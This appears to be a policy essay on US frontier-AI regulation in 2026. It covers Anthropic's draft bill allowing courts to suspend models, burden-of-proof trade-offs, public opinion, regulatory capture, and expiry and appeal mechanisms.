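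In April 2026, the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. The department claimed that the law violates equal protection by making developers discriminate and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Days later, a judge protected companies from penalties while the court considered an injunction. The two sides had jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). The Colorado law is about bias, so the case reveals little about rules against catastrophes, but it does show that the federal government will help companies fight state AI laws.

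Federal law can also override, or preempt, state law. A president can't normally do that alone, and an executive order of December 2025 instead told federal agencies to identify where existing law already did. Faegre Drinker wrote in spring 2026 that the agencies hadn't done this, which left the states waiting. Congress would have to provide a clear answer.

### Two ways to place the burden of proof

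In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that outside evaluators would grade frontier models every 180 days, and that a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

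The Commerce Department would have to make that case to the court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. The judges would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

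Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argued in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared it to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. After June, Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse. But a company that could lose billions from a shutdown also has an interest in making shutdowns difficult.

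The opposite approach makes the developer earn release, as a drug company must. The two approaches can be compared by asking how sure a court should be. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, C the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and D the cost of leaving it available if it is dangerous. Blocking is better when

p > C / (C + D).

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. That standard is right only if suspending a harmless model costs as much as leaving a dangerous one available. If a 45-day suspension of a harmless model costs $1 billion and leaving a dangerous one available costs $49 billion, the court should block any model with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. A court that required a 50% chance would leave a model with a 20% chance on sale, accepting an expected cost of $9.8 billion to avoid one of $0.8 billion. The draft's wording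 could permit a lower standard, because Commerce would have to prove only that there is a risk, not that a disaster will happen. Much would depend on whether judges accepted that a 20% chance is an "imminent risk".

When test results are ambiguous, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic spent at least sixteen months unsure whether its models had crossed its lower biology threshold. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer in that position could keep selling its models, but if it had to prove them safe to get a permit, it might never get one.

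Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, so a compromise can assign them to different parties. Rasser would require developers to submit to a 30-day review before release but leave the burden of proof on the government. The government's orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines.

| | Anthropic's draft | Permit before release | Rasser's review |
|---|---|---|---|
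| Who must persuade | Commerce, in court | The developer | The government, after a compulsory review |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model stays available | The model stays off the market | No restriction lasts |
| Who bears the cost of a late finding | The public | The developer and its customers | The public, after a short delay |
| How someone could abuse it | A developer hides evidence | An official withholds approval | A developer stalls until the deadline passes |

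A 30-day review is too short for a laboratory trial, so for biology it would also need default safeguards that stay on while the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's schedule has a similar problem, because time horizons roughly triple in 180 days at the current rate.

Anthropic's draft would also preempt the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Commerce Department couldn't set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei conceded in December that the preemption clauses were too broad and said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum.

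### Public opinion

Public support can give a rule some of the authority that evidence about individual developers can't. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

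Given these figures, it is hard to call a slowdown a fringe demand. They don't show that people want a 15% cap, or would still want it if it delayed a cancer drug. The 73% also includes both people who are mildly uneasy and people who are terrified. A majority can be unfair to a minority, so even overwhelming support for restricting one unpopular company wouldn't justify doing so.

A poll also cannot establish how dangerous a model is. Drawing on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Ball separates questions for the public, such as how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, from technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is. He thinks that politicians are badly placed to answer the technical questions, and that officials tried to answer them in June in a hurry, with little expertise and a grudge against the company.

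### Capture by large firms

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The rival FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would license evaluators instead. Rasser also wants several evaluators to compete, but only if a public agency accredits them.

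Some critics think such an agency would itself be captured. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because the June shutdown began with one company's private report to a cabinet secretary. He proposes fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders, a waiting period before they can join the industry, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. The agency needs enough money to run its own tests, because otherwise it has to rely on what companies tell it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year.

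Fixed rules give companies fewer chances to win over an official, since nobody negotiates over each model. But large firms can still lobby Congress over where to set thresholds, and they may also welcome expensive duties that start-ups can't afford.

### Expiry dates, appeals and published reasons

Officials who impose a burden before they have proof can at least limit how long it lasts. In an emergency, Rasser's proposed agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then order a temporary remedy, but would have to publish an unclassified finding and, within 30 days, issue a written decision. Remedies would range from a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to a full emergency order for an acute threat. Under these rules, the government would have had to give reasons for the June restrictions, and could have ordered a patch instead of cutting off users worldwide.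 The restrictions might not have ended sooner, since they lasted only 18 days.

Publishing the reasons for an order also helps companies it doesn't name. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* suggests that Commerce could have explained the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness. OpenAI could then have checked GPT-5.6 for that weakness before launch.

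Rules that cover a whole class of models also need a way to be changed or ended. LawAI notes that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, had almost no mechanism for updating its thresholds. An expiry date makes legislators defend a rule again after, say, two years. If evaluators are still behind by then, legislators will know little more about the danger, but they can find out what the rule cost, how many researchers its filters blocked, and whether covered developers had fewer incidents than exempt ones. Renewal could depend on a published review of those facts.

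Exemptions free developers of harmless models from the rules, but they also give officials discretion again. If an agency publishes its criteria and each decision, a rejected applicant can at least see whether a competitor with a similar model got better treatment. The companies that OpenAI left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no published criteria to check.

People other than the developer should also be able to appeal. Legion told the court that losing Fable was making its business less viable, although nobody had accused it of anything. People a dangerous model might harm have no obvious way to appeal when officials decide not to act. Congress could let state attorneys general or independent evaluators ask a court to review that decision, and give the court a short deadline to rule.
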